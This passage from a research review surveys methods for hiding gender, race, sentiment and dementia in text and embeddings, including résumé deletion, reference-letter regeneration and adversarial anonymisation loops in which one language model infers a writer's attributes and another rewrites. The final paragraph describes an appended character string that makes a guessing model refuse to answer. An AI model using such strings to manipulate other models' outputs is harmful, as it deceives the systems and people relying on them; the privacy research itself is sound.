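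Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the biographies from *Bias in Bios*. Before erasure, a classifier predicted people's professions with 79.3% accuracy, and the typical gap between men and women in the share classified correctly was 0.198. After erasure, accuracy was 77.3% and the gap was 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap to 0.158, which undid much of the gain in fairness. LEACE equalises the average embeddings of all men and all women, but differences can remain between, for example, male and female nurses, and a retrained classifier can use them.

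### Whether the test favoured mean projection

Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured leakage with a linear classifier, which mean projection is designed to defeat. Once mean projection had made the group averages equal, a score near 0.5 was almost certain, apart from sampling error. The language models had no such advantage because their rewrites weren't designed to defeat a particular classifier.

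A nonlinear classifier might recover much more sentiment from the edited embeddings, as one did with gender from the word embeddings. It might also recover more from the rewritten reviews, so mean projection could still leave less recoverable sentiment than rewriting, though the experiment does not show how much less.

Mean projection also had more information than the prompted models. It needs a sentiment label for every review used to calculate the averages, whereas the prompted models were given three examples. And because sentiment and topic were nearly unrelated, removing the sentiment direction removed almost no information about topic. In the simulations by Neubrander and colleagues, the variable to be removed was correlated with content the researchers needed, and LEACE erased that content too.

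With some embedding methods, even a linear classifier can still predict the protected attribute. Liu and colleagues trained their model for summarising hospital notes against an adversary that tried to predict the patient's recorded gender. The best version reduced a logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender from 0.769 to 0.700, still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The quality of the summaries stayed about the same.

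The linear test is appropriate when the embeddings will go into a linear model, such as a logistic regression that a social scientist uses to estimate propensities. It gives little evidence about whether a recruiter or a chatbot could infer the attribute from the text.

### Embeddings that match no real text

Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues worry that an edited embedding may match no real text, and mean projection's good score does not rule this out. An embedding that kept the facts of the security-program review but hid its sentiment might match no real text, and a system trained on embeddings of real reviews could respond to it unpredictably.

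This matters less if the system is trained on the edited embeddings, because it can learn to use whatever information remains. For systems already in use, an experiment by Belrose and colleagues gives some support to the worry. They erased part-of-speech information from every layer of language models and measured how well the models still predicted text. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's error rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with an earlier linear method. Removing random directions left the error at 0.69. Both erasure methods remove the same linear information at each layer, so losing that information cannot explain the difference between them. The earlier method probably did more damage because it moved the model's internal states further from those the model normally produces.

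### Using rewritten text to train fairer embeddings

Language models can also help with embeddings by supplying training examples. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Content Conditional Debiasing for Fair Text Embedding*, had ChatGPT and Gemini rewrite sentences from news commentary into male, female and neutral versions. This produced about 43,000 sets of three from each model. They then trained an embedding model *f* so that the male and female versions of a text would be equally far from the neutral one:

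‖*f*(male) − *f*(neutral)‖ = ‖*f*(female) − *f*(neutral)‖.

A second part of the training penalised changes to the embeddings of neutral texts, so that the model would keep what it already knew.

Deng and colleagues have a different aim from text distillation. They want the embedding of a text about a father raising a child to keep the information that he is a father, but they want to break the association between raising a child and one gender. Placing the neutral version at equal distances from the male and female versions does not hide gender either. If the neutral version is at 0, the male one at −1 and the female one at +1, the distances are equal, but a classifier can tell the male and female versions apart every time.

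The rewriting was fairly reliable. A check that counted gendered words found all three versions correct in 83.4% of Gemini's sets and 82.2% of ChatGPT's. But word counts miss some errors. One published example changes a politician's gender and also turns Néstor Kirchner, a former president of Argentina, into "her wife and predecessor". To improve the prompt, the researchers repeatedly took the faulty rewrite in which the model had the most confidence, corrected it by hand and added it to the examples.

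The embeddings became fairer on several tests. In one search test, texts about men and women should rank first equally often. The average deviation from an even split fell from 0.16 to 0.11 when BERT was trained on Gemini's rewrites, but rose to 0.29 when it was trained on variants made from a list of gendered words. On a test of gender stereotypes, where 50 is ideal, BERT's score fell from 59.7 to 54.9 with Gemini's rewrites, but the word list did slightly better at 53.5.

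Deng and colleagues also report that average performance on four language tasks rose from 72.0 to 76.6. The whole increase comes from one task, which rose from 38.0 to 56.3. The other three averaged 83.3 both before and after training, so the results are better evidence that the training did no harm than that it improved the model.

The experiments covered only gender, recorded as male or female. Deng and colleagues cite research in which fairer embeddings only sometimes led to fairer decisions, so an employer who used these embeddings to screen applicants would still have to compare the decisions for men and women.

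## Gender and race in résumés, reference letters and medical records

Gender and race, unlike sentiment in the product reviews, are correlated with much of the information that résumés and hospital notes have to keep, such as people's work, education and illnesses. Researchers have deleted gendered words from real résumés and used trained models to regenerate sentences in real reference letters. They have also found that language models added their own clues to gender when writing résumés from scratch.

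### Deleting words from real résumés

Parasurama and Sedoc ran their experiments in 2021, before people could ask a language model to rewrite a document. They had 709,000 résumés that applicants had sent to eight information-technology firms in the United States. The data included each applicant's self-reported gender and whether the firm had called them back.

Pairing each man with a similarly qualified woman left a sample of 348,000 résumés. With nothing removed, a classifier using word counts predicted gender in this sample with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 in the full collection. Differences in measured qualifications therefore explained little of the classifier's ability to predict gender.

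They then removed more and more of the text.

| Removed from the résumés | Classifier | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words | Word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird | 0.82 |
| Also the 100 most predictive words | BigBird | 0.81 |
| Also the 1,000 most predictive words | BigBird | 0.78 |
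| Also the 10,000 most predictive words | BigBird | 0.72 |
| Also the 20,000 most predictive words | BigBird | 0.64 |
| Also the 40,000 most predictive words | BigBird | 0.54 |

Switching to BigBird, which reads words in context, undid most of the apparent progress. A more careful list of gendered words would have caught some of the remaining clues. The researchers' list included "he", "she", "her" and "him" but omitted "his", "mom", "lady" and "actress", all of which were among BigBird's 20 most predictive words for one gender or the other. The researchers deleted "fraternity" and "sorority" but kept the Greek letters that name these student societies, so "psi" and "chi" still pointed to men and "zeta" to women. "Wellesley", a women's college, also remained.

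Other predictive words describe what an applicant can do. "Forklift" was one of the 20 strongest clues that an applicant was a man, and "receptionist" and "secretarial" were among the 20 strongest for women. An employer with a warehouse needs to know who can drive a forklift. Separability fails here because a single word conveys both gender and a qualification.

### How much screening performance deletion costs

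Parasurama and Sedoc used SHAP values to find the most predictive words. These values estimate how much each word contributes to a prediction by changing the text and measuring how the prediction changes. If masking "baseball" greatly lowers the predicted probability that an applicant is a man, "baseball" gets a high value for that résumé. Combining the values across résumés gives an overall ranking of words.

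Parasurama and Sedoc also trained a screening model to predict callbacks from the résumé and job details, then tested it and the gender classifier on the same résumés as they deleted more words. Screening performance did not decline until the AUC for gender had fallen to about 0.70, after they had deleted between 10,000 and 20,000 words. They concluded that hiding gender completely would make the screening model useless. They say that deleting 5,000 words hides gender perfectly, but they measured an AUC of 0.76 at that point. The AUC came close to 0.5 only when they deleted 40,000 words.

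The gender information that could be removed without other losses still left a lot behind. If the classifier's scores for men and for women follow normal curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.70 corresponds to an accuracy of about 64%. A decision rule using those scores could accept men and women at rates 29 percentage points apart. At an AUC of 0.82, the gap could be 48 points.

The true trade-off may be better or worse than this curve shows. The gender classifier was frozen at this stage, and a retrained one would probably have recovered more gender information. But the screening model was also trained on résumés without these deletions, then applied to résumés with thousands of words missing. Retraining it on the shortened résumés might have improved its performance.

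The model predicted whether a firm had called the applicant back, so its performance measures how well it reproduces past recruiters' decisions. If those recruiters preferred men, a model that can't detect gender will match their decisions less often, and some of the measured drop in performance would be an improvement in fairness. The curve doesn't show how much of the drop comes from this and how much comes from losing real information about skills.

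The researchers also tried word embeddings with a gender direction removed by an earlier method. The AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.67. The method was designed to break associations such as the one between "computer programmer" and men, and it had little effect on the other clues to gender in a résumé.

### Regenerating sentences in reference letters

Deletion leaves gaps that may make the text hard for a human reader to follow. *Detect and Perturb* (He, Majumder and McAuley, 2021) presents DEPEN, a method that removes the clues and then writes a complete new sentence. The paper tests DEPEN on 29,170 reference letters for applicants to a graduate programme in computer science at a US university. The data also include each applicant's gender, nationality and admission decision.

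DEPEN uses models trained for the purpose instead of a prompt:

1. A classifier learns to predict an applicant's gender from single sentences.
2. The method masks the words to which the classifier pays most attention.
3. Another model, trained to restore masked sentences, writes a full sentence from the words that remain.
4. During the writing, the method repeatedly adjusts this model's internal state so that the predicted gender moves toward 50–50.

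The last step is necessary because the writing model was trained on ordinary letters and often fills a gap with another gendered word. One referee wrote that a student's course made "this lovely girl really popular". Without this step, the model called her a "young man", whereas with it the sentence described a "young student" who would "really shine".

For two genders, the adjustment reduces the quantity

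−½[log *p* + log(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the predicted probability that the sentence is about a woman. With natural logarithms it equals 1.20 at *p* = 0.9 and reaches its minimum of 0.69 at *p* = 0.5. The method therefore doesn't need examples of neutral letters, which nobody had. But it only makes a sentence look neutral to the model that supplies *p*, which is weaker than making it independent of gender.

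The table compares DEPEN with simpler methods. Word overlap is the BLEU score, which is 1 if the rewritten sentences are identical to the originals.

| Version of the letters | Accuracy for gender | Word overlap | Accuracy for admission decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.925 | 1.00 | 0.632 |
| Replacing listed words | 0.740 | 0.88 | 0.633 |
| Masking and refilling only | 0.755 | 0.44 | 0.617 |
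| Adjustment only | 0.500 | 0.08 | 0.587 |
| DEPEN | 0.516 | 0.64 | 0.630 |

Replacing words from a list did slightly better than masking and refilling, and it kept twice as much of the original wording. Almost all of DEPEN's advantage over the list came from the adjustment toward 50–50.

The fall from 92.5% to 51.6% probably overstates how much gender information DEPEN removes. He and colleagues do not describe retraining the gender classifier on the regenerated sentences, so the test resembles the last stage of the résumé experiment. DEPEN also has more opportunity than deletion to exploit a frozen classifier, because it chooses new words by their effect on a gender prediction. In one sentence it replaced "Her" with "Heragur's", an invented name that may have made gender harder for the classifier to predict but would confuse an admissions committee.

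The evidence that the letters kept their useful content is weaker still. Accuracy in predicting admission decisions hardly changed, from 63.2% for the original letters to 63.0% for the rewritten ones, but accuracy also falls little when the content is lost. Using the adjustment without masking produced nonsense, turning a sentence about a student who played basketball into one about "The Duchess of Amida Costa Rica". A classifier still predicted admission correctly for 58.7% of these outputs.

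Nationality was harder to hide than gender. The researchers grouped applicants into four nationalities, and a classifier identified the right one for 74.9% of the original sentences. A list of country names and characteristic phrases lowered this only to 74.7%, while DEPEN lowered it to 52.4%. The clues were often ordinary words. Letters for American students mentioned "extracurricular" activities more often than letters for Chinese students did, so DEPEN changed the word to "social/cultural", which is close in meaning but leaves out sports.

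He and colleagues warn that removing bias can also remove meaningful information or subtly change a sentence's meaning. They recommend the method when someone can check the output, such as a referee revising their own letter.

### Résumés that reveal a gender the model was told

In real documents, it is hard to tell which clues come from a person's life and which come from the way someone wrote about them. Leininger and colleagues avoided this problem with their model-written German résumés. They started with 30 profiles from a German job-matching company, which gave each applicant's skills, education and preferences but no name, age or gender. Each model then wrote a résumé for every pairing of a profile with one of 40 names, half of them men's and half women's, for a total of 1,200 résumés per model.

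Each profile appeared equally often with men's and women's names, so the qualifications the researchers supplied could not reveal gender. Any difference between the two sets of résumés had to come from the model's response to the name. The prompt also asked the model to add realistic details wherever the profile lacked information, which left it a lot to invent.

After removing the names and neutralising the job titles, the researchers trained new classifiers on the edited résumés. They kept all résumés based on the same profile in the same set, either training or test.

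| Model that wrote the résumés | Accuracy for gender | AUC for gender | Accuracy for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.825 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.521 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.670 | 0.754 | 0.500 |

For GPT-4o-mini's résumés, the simple classifiers used about five words on average and still predicted gender correctly 82.5% of the time. By the 2*a* − 1 formula, a screening rule based on those words could accept men and women at rates 65 percentage points apart. The gap could be 75 points for Gemini's résumés and 34 for Qwen's.

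Stereotypes explain little of this. Leininger and colleagues also counted words from published lists of assertive and caring language and found no consistent difference between the résumés for men's and women's names. Qwen did use "sport" and "ergebnisorientiert" (goal-oriented) more often for men. For all three models, however, the main clue was the choice between near-synonyms.

These were small models from 2024 and 2025, and the study gives little basis for predicting how larger ones would behave. Across three sizes of Qwen, accuracy in recovering gender rose slightly with size, from 63.6% to 68.7%, but the AUC was highest for the middle one. Sampling each next word from 64 candidates instead of 20 made gender harder to recover at every size, probably because more varied wording makes the model's word choices for each gender less consistent.

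### Whether the neutralising rule left a marker

The researchers' rule replaced both *Fachmann* (a male specialist) and *Fachfrau* (a female one) with *Fach-mann/-frau*, but left *Fachkraft* unchanged because it was already neutral.

Suppose that a model writes 100 résumés for men's names, using *Fachmann* in 60 and *Fachkraft* in 40. In 100 résumés for women's names, it uses *Fachfrau* in 10 and *Fachkraft* in 90. A classifier that labels a résumé "man" if it contains *Fachmann* and "woman" otherwise will be right for 80% of the résumés. The table shows the results under different rules.

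| Rule | Best accuracy from these words |
|---|---|
| No change | 80% |
| Merge *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* | 75% |
| Merge them and delete *Fachkraft* | 75% |
| Merge all three words | 50% |

After the first merger, the combined form appears in 60 of the men's résumés and 10 of the women's, so a word that looks neutral now indicates a man. Deleting *Fachkraft* as well doesn't help, because a classifier can still use the absence of the combined form. The signal disappears only if the rule merges all three words.

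Similarly, with GPT-4o-mini, the classifier used both *Fachkraft* and the combined form as clues in all 30 repetitions of the test. The rule left a marker in the text, but the underlying difference came from the model, which used a gendered form more often for men. A plausible explanation is that German writers often use *Fachkraft* as an inclusive alternative, and the model used inclusive language more often for women.

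A better rule for these words would probably not be enough. In Gemini's résumés, which leaked the most, the clue to a man's name was *Profi*, a short word for a professional that the rule did not cover. Someone would have to add it to the list and then look for others. Leininger and colleagues recommend a step that detects and neutralises such word choices, but they did not measure how well gender could be predicted after merging *Fachkraft* with the other forms. It is therefore unclear how much of the 82.5% depended on the gap in the rule.

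### A larger experiment in English

A study published in November 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found the same kind of leakage in English. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six language models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random in the prompts. After they removed direct references to gender, a classifier identified the assigned gender with 81% accuracy.

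If men and women were equally common in the test, 81% allows a gap of 62 percentage points in acceptance rates. The figure is close to the one for GPT-4o-mini in German, which suggests that the problem is not limited to languages with gendered job titles. But the two figures are not strictly comparable, because Bot Mutiny does not describe the classifier or explain how the researchers removed the direct references.

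The study's registration, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, also includes a planned condition in which the models are not told the applicant's gender. This control can show whether a model's default résumé looks more like the ones it writes for men or for women.

The researchers also asked the models for gender neutrality, but much of the bias remained, Bot Mutiny reports. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, an outside expert quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), considers such requests almost useless and says many companies rely on them. The researchers did reduce some of the differences in what the models wrote by giving them more detail about the applicant's education and experience.

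The gender signal may enter mainly where the model has to invent something, which would explain the effect of added detail. A model given an applicant's education, for example, doesn't have to invent a degree that seems to suit a woman. If this explanation is right, a model that rewrites a complete human-written résumé should add fewer clues to gender than one that writes a résumé from a name and an occupation. Neither the German nor the English experiment tested this, because the models wrote new documents in both.

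The results still matter for text distillation, because the rewriting model's input usually reveals the attribute it is supposed to hide. The name and pronouns in the nurse's reference show that the candidate is a woman, which may affect the neutral words the model chooses. It might describe women as "considerate" and men as "dependable" without using any gendered words. Leininger and colleagues suggest that applicants leave names out of their prompts. An employer could likewise use an ordinary program to delete names and pronouns before a model processes the text, though other clues would remain.

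Removing clues that a model has added also loses less information than removing clues that come from a person's life. In the German study, men's and women's names came with identical profiles, so a perfect rewriter could remove all trace of gender without losing anything from the profiles. The minimum error from Zhao and Gordon's theorem would be zero, because equal numbers of men and women would be qualified. In the real résumés, however, "forklift" was both a clue to gender and a skill, so removing the clue would also remove the skill.

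### Ethnicity and cultural markers

Half of the names in the German study were common among Germans and half among people of Turkish origin. The classifiers predicted ethnicity little or no better than chance, so the résumés contained no clue to ethnicity as strong and regular as *Fachkraft* was for gender.

This does not establish that ethnicity was hidden. The researchers preferred the simplest classifier whose error was close to the best, because they wanted to identify a few reliable words. As a result, the ethnicity classifiers for GPT-4o-mini used fewer than two words on average and gave them almost no weight. A classifier that ignores the text will score exactly 50% even if weak clues remain. Classifiers did find a slight signal in the résumés by Qwen's largest version, with 56.6% accuracy.

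Even when the classifiers' average performance is near chance, the rewriting can fail completely for some individuals. In GPT-4o-mini's résumés, the classifiers most often selected the word *Muttersprache* (mother tongue), mainly from entries listing Turkish as the applicant's native language. A reader can infer the applicant's background from such an entry, even if few résumés contain one. Deleting the entry protects the applicant but also hides a skill from an employer with Turkish-speaking customers.

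Tan, Khoo and colleagues studied clues of this kind, using markers for male applicants in Singapore that included robotics club membership. Leininger and colleagues summarise the study's result as showing that subtle cultural markers in anonymised résumés can still produce demographic disparities when language models assist with hiring.

This result is compatible with the one for the American résumés, where deleting hobbies left the AUC for gender at 0.75, because the two experiments measured different things. The AUC is calculated across all applicants, so hobbies add little to it if few applicants mention them or if other words already reveal the same information. A hobby can still affect the decision about an applicant who does mention it. An employer who left hobbies in because deleting them didn't change the AUC would be ignoring that risk.

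### Race in hospital notes

The evidence on race here comes from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which Liu and colleagues used to summarise hospital notes. Their classifiers chose among five categories of recorded race, with equal numbers of patients in each, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

In one test, the researchers added an instruction about demographic neutrality to the prompt, much as a hospital might try first. They then examined the model's internal vectors just before it began to write. A classifier identified the recorded race of 23.4% of patients (interval 21.8% to 25.1%) from the vector for the last word of the prompt, and of about 32% from the average of the vectors for all the words.

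The instruction could hardly have prevented this, because it applies only to how the model writes the summary. The notes remain in the prompt, and the averaged vector includes every word of them. Liu and colleagues suggest that clues to race are spread across many words, which would also explain why they were hard to remove through training. The researchers trained the model to make race unpredictable from the averaged vector, but even in the best version a classifier predicted race correctly for 30.8% of patients.

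The training worked better on the vector for the last word. The classifier's accuracy fell to 20.3%, almost exactly chance, after 1,200 training steps, but rose again to 22.7% after 2,000. A hospital that used the final version would have lost most of the improvement, so the researchers recommend testing saved versions and choosing among them.

The neutrality instruction also added general terms from its own wording, such as "race" or "racial identity", to about 46% of the summaries written with it. These terms did not disclose any patient's race, but they have no place in a medical summary.

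The relevant test for doctors and anyone else who reads only the output is whether the summary itself reveals race. A classifier identified the recorded race from 30.6% of the summaries the model wrote with a prompt alone, 29.9% of those by the version trained to hide race in the last word's vector, and 29.8% of those written by hospital staff. The model's summaries therefore revealed about as much about race as the human ones, and the training had almost no effect on the text even though it nearly erased race from that vector.

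Some of this information has to stay. Sickle-cell disease is much more common among Black Americans, and leaving it out of a summary to hide a patient's race could be dangerous. Other clues may come from the way staff write about different patients, and a rewriter could remove those without medical harm. The overall accuracy reflects both kinds of clue. Comparing patients who have the same diagnoses and treatments, much as Parasurama and Sedoc compared men and women with similar qualifications, would show how much of the signal comes from the writing.

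## Rewriting text against a model that guesses the attribute

A fixed list of words misses any clue that isn't on it, such as *Profi* in the German résumés. To find such clues, privacy researchers use adversarial anonymisation, in which one language model guesses a writer's attributes and names its evidence, and a second model rewrites the passages that revealed them. These steps repeat until the guess fails or a set number of rounds has passed.

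### Two rounds on one comment

Suppose a man wants to hide his sex in this invented comment on a running forum:

> My wife thinks I'm mad to start marathon training six months after prostate surgery, but my physio has cleared me for 10 km. My old rugby knee is the real problem. Any tips for strengthening it?

In the first round, the guesser answers "male, certain" and cites the prostate surgery and, as weaker evidence, the wife. The rewriter produces:

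> My partner thinks I'm mad to start marathon training six months after surgery, but my physio has cleared me for 10 km. My old rugby knee is the real problem. Any tips for strengthening it?

In the second round, the guesser outputs "probably male" because most rugby players are men. The rewriter changes "my old rugby knee" to "an old knee injury". The guesser can no longer predict the attribute, so the loop stops.

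Other runners can still answer the question about the knee, but someone who has had the same operation can no longer warn the writer about running too soon after it. The first edit therefore removed information useful for the task along with the clue.

The guesser turns the current text *t*<sub>i</sub> into a set of guesses *A*<sub>i</sub>, and the rewriter uses *t*<sub>i</sub> and *A*<sub>i</sub> to write *t*<sub>i+1</sub>. Neither model receives earlier versions of the text, so the guesser can use only what an outsider would read.

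### Where the loop comes from

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) carried out the first comprehensive study of how well language models infer personal attributes from text. They found that common anonymisation tools did not prevent this inference. Those tools mask names, places and dates, but they leave many other clues. For example, one commenter recalled walking past "this left shark thing" after final exams, which places them in Glendale, Arizona, where a dancer in a shark costume became famous at the 2015 Super Bowl.

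A year later, the same group used the attack as a defence in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024). They tested the loop on comments from 426 Reddit profiles, which human readers had labelled for age, sex, location, place of birth, occupation, education, income and relationship status. GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the labels correctly from the original comments and 66.3% after a Microsoft tool had masked the comments. When GPT-4 also ran the loop, its accuracy fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five.

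The rewrites also preserved more meaning than masking did. Fifty people rated versions of synthetic comments for preserved meaning on a scale from 0 to 1, giving the loop 0.73 and the masking tool 0.47. The loop's score fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three, so the extra privacy came with some loss of meaning.

The guesser's feedback accounts for much of the result. When Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 anonymise the comments repeatedly without showing it any guesses, five rounds hid less than two rounds of the full loop. The two-step prompt for product reviews also lacked this feedback, since no model checked whether the rewrite still revealed the sentiment.

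Specific facts were easier to hide than broad ones. After three rounds of rewriting, GPT-4 correctly identified the writer's city in only 1.3% of cases but the country in 46.1%. A text usually reveals a city through a few particular references, while spelling, prices and holidays can all point to a country. Gender is more like country, because many features of a text can point to it.

### What people do without the explanation

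In the user study for *Beyond PII*, 240 people in the United States each rewrote four short synthetic comments. They knew which attribute a model could infer, but not which words revealed it. Given the same information, ChatGPT blocked the inference in 50% of the texts, while the participants succeeded in 28% of their attempts.

Rescriber succeeded on 24% of the comments in which it found personal information when it used placeholders, and on 12% when it used vaguer wording. It found personal information in 78% of comments, so the rates over all comments would be about 19% and 9%.

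The researchers classified 124 of the participants' rewrites by strategy. Some rewrites used more than one.

| Strategy | Share of rewrites using it | Share of these that blocked the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 37% |
| Deleting words | 33% | 63% |
| Generalising | 19% | 67% |
| Adding ambiguity | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

These success rates overstate how often ordinary rewrites succeed, because the researchers tried to select equal numbers of successes and failures. If half the sample were successes, the rates among all the participants' rewrites would be roughly 18% for paraphrasing and 43% for generalising. The figure for ambiguity is based on only 14 rewrites.

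Paraphrasing usually failed because it changed the wording but kept the detail that revealed the attribute. One participant changed the taxi driver's phrase "driving them around" to "gave them rides", which still suggests a driver. ChatGPT used "interacting with them" instead, and the model could no longer infer the job.

Generalising works if the vaguer description fits enough other people or places. A comment about a ghost in Munich's Residenz palace mentioned an executed monarch and ornate halls. ChatGPT changed the palace's name to "a famous palace", but few palaces have such a story, and the guessing model still guessed Munich. A participant blocked the inference by also changing the monarch to a man and deleting "ornate".

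Even a very vague phrase can fail to hide an attribute if the most likely guess is correct. When Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member", the model still inferred that the writer was married, on the grounds that people with families often are.

### Aiming at the words the guesser uses

A model's explanation may leave out words that influenced its guess. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each earlier word when it produces the next one.

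The TRACE method gives Llama 2 the text followed by a question about the attribute. It records the attention weights in the model's last layer just before the answer and picks out the words with the highest total weight. The rewriter receives these words and the guesser's step-by-step reasoning.

On SynthPAI, a collection of synthetic Reddit-style comments, GPT-4o guessed 70.6% of attributes correctly from the originals. When GPT-4o also did the rewriting, its accuracy fell to 41.9% after the earlier loop and 33.9% after TRACE. On another synthetic collection, TRACE did no better than the loop, at 26.7% against 25.7%. TRACE helped more there when the weaker GPT-3.5 did the rewriting, cutting GPT-4o's accuracy from 39.1% to 28.4%. TRACE also kept less content than the loop, scoring 86.7 out of 100 against 88.3 in one comparison and 80.8 against 91.7 in another.

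Results by attribute, with Llama 2 as the guesser, varied widely.

| Attribute | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy after TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 84% | 15% |
| Gender | 79% | 53% |
| Location | 74% | 7% |
| Relationship status | 57% | 29% |
| Income | 51% | 41% |
| Occupation | 51% | 17% |
| Age | 36% | 24% |
| Education | 16% | 15% |

Yan and colleagues cite gender as a case where anonymisation is not enough. But if the texts came from equal numbers of men and women, random guessing would be right half the time, so the model's 53% accuracy could mean that the rewriting worked almost perfectly. The result for location looks better mainly because there are many more places to choose from. The gender figures are also consistent with a sample of only 53 texts, which would give a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 percentage points. The true accuracy could then be about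 66%, which would allow a 32-point gap in acceptance rates between men and women. An employer therefore cannot tell from this test whether the rewritten texts are safe to use.

### Training the rewriter

The loop needs several calls to a large model for every text, and the text's owner may have to send private text to the company that runs the model. Running the loop with a small model on the owner's computer avoids both problems, but *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that small models can destroy much of a text's usefulness.

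One remedy is to train the small model on a large model's outputs. In *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, large models run the loop on a set of texts, and the researchers record each version, guess and quality rating. A small model then learns from these records to rewrite, to guess the attribute and to judge how much meaning survives, so it can run the loop alone. *GRASP* (2026) trains a small model in the same three skills and adds reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and learns to favour those with higher scores. A model that checks its own rewrites will probably miss the same clues when checking as it did when rewriting.

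Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting*, used reinforcement learning without a guesser in the loop. They trained a version of Llama with about 3 billion parameters to maximise a weighted sum of five scores:

*R* = λ₁*r*₁ + λ₂*r*₂ + … + λ₅*r*₅.

One score rewards text that is close in meaning to the original, and two others reward similar length and correct formatting. For privacy, one score penalises every name, place or organisation left in the text. The last compares the writing style with that of earlier texts and pushes unusual writers toward a more common style.

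The researchers tested the model on Yelp and IMDb reviews, where a classifier had to identify the author from ten candidates, and on tweets, where it had to predict gender. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores, and the comparison column shows the range for three other rewriting methods.

| Texts | What the classifier predicts | Trained rewriter | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Author | 0.51 | 0.66 to 0.68 |
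| IMDb | Author | 0.49 | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Twitter | Gender | 0.36 | 0.50 to 0.60 |

Classifiers predicted the sentiment of the rewritten texts with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.82, the best or second-best result on each collection. But Shi and colleagues report no scores for the original texts, so the size of the reduction is unknown. They also give conflicting accounts of whether the classifiers were trained on original or rewritten text. This matters because a classifier trained only on original text would make the rewriter look better than it is.

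The gender score of 0.36 is hard to interpret. If it averages the F1 scores for men and women, and the two groups are the same size, random guessing would score about 0.50 and giving everyone the same label would score about 0.33. A classifier that labelled nearly all the rewritten tweets "male" could therefore score 0.36 even if it still ranked women's tweets differently from men's. AUC would have revealed that difference.

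A published example also raises doubts about whether the rewrites preserve the content. The original review describes a quiet neighbourhood bar in Old Metairie, a suburb of New Orleans. The rewrite moves it to an invented "Oakwood district" and calls it a "concealed residential gathering spot". A reader could no longer tell that it was a bar. Yet the average similarity score for the Yelp reviews was 0.92 out of 1.

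### Hiding signs of dementia in speech

In *DiDOTS*, Woszczyk and Demetriou (2025) tried to hide a medical condition, dementia, instead of a demographic attribute. People with dementia tend to hesitate more, use simpler words and speak less precisely, and an employer or insurer could detect these patterns in a transcript. The researchers used recordings of people with and without dementia describing the same picture of a boy taking a cookie while a sink overflows.

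Their method combines text distillation with knowledge distillation. Mistral 7B rewrote about 1,200 transcribed sentences, and a model one-fiftieth of its size learned to imitate the rewrites. The most useful prompt was a request for a clear, concise sentence with the same meaning and no hesitations, and it did not mention dementia. For example, the small model turned a rambling sentence with a stutter into a short, fluent statement that the mother had left the water on and the sink was overflowing.

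The researchers tested each method with two types of classifier, one using BERT and the other using word frequencies. They used both frozen classifiers and classifiers retrained on a mixture of original and rewritten sentences. The table gives F1 scores for detecting dementia and an automatic score for how well each method preserved meaning.

| Version of the sentences | BERT, frozen | BERT, retrained | Word frequencies, frozen | Word frequencies, retrained | Meaning |
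|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary paraphrasing model | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| DiDOTS | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.85 |

Mistral seems to have hidden most signs of dementia from the frozen BERT classifier, but retraining the classifier brought its score almost back to the original level. DiDOTS did better against the retrained classifier, but its scores were only 0.01 to 0.03 below those for ordinary paraphrasing. On a second set of recordings, which the researchers transcribed automatically, DiDOTS and ordinary paraphrasing had the same average score after retraining.

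The original score of 0.65 was also low. If it is the F1 score for the dementia group, a classifier that labelled every sentence "dementia" would score about 0.63. Single sentences therefore contained little evidence of dementia that these classifiers could use. Whole transcripts can reveal far more. Woszczyk and Demetriou cite a classifier that was right for 89.6% of speakers when the transcripts included pauses and hesitations.

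The rewrites kept the meaning fairly well. On a scale from 1 to 5, human raters gave Mistral 3.86, DiDOTS 3.75 and the paraphrasing model 3.55. Mistral and the other large models sometimes made serious errors. For example, one turned "looks like they dried" into "looks well-hydrated". With most prompts, about 4% of the outputs had such errors, and the researchers report that the small model did not learn to make them.

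Results from another prompt show how a privacy score can mislead. The prompt included sample sentences from healthy speakers and lowered the frozen BERT score to 0.18, the best result for Mistral. But Mistral often copied content from the samples. For example, it could add a mother, a little girl and a stolen cookie to a sentence about looking at a picture. With retraining, the BERT score rose to 0.50.

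### Whether the protection holds against another guesser

All these methods define success as a particular model's failure to guess the attribute. Yan and colleagues developed an extreme case, which leaves the text unchanged and searches for a string of characters to add at the end that makes the guessing model refuse to answer. This cut Llama 2's accuracy from 53.7% to 1.7%, while similarity of meaning stayed at 98%. The technique beats every rewriter described here on those two measures, but the writer's words still contain every clue, and a human reader or a classifier trained on such texts could use them all.

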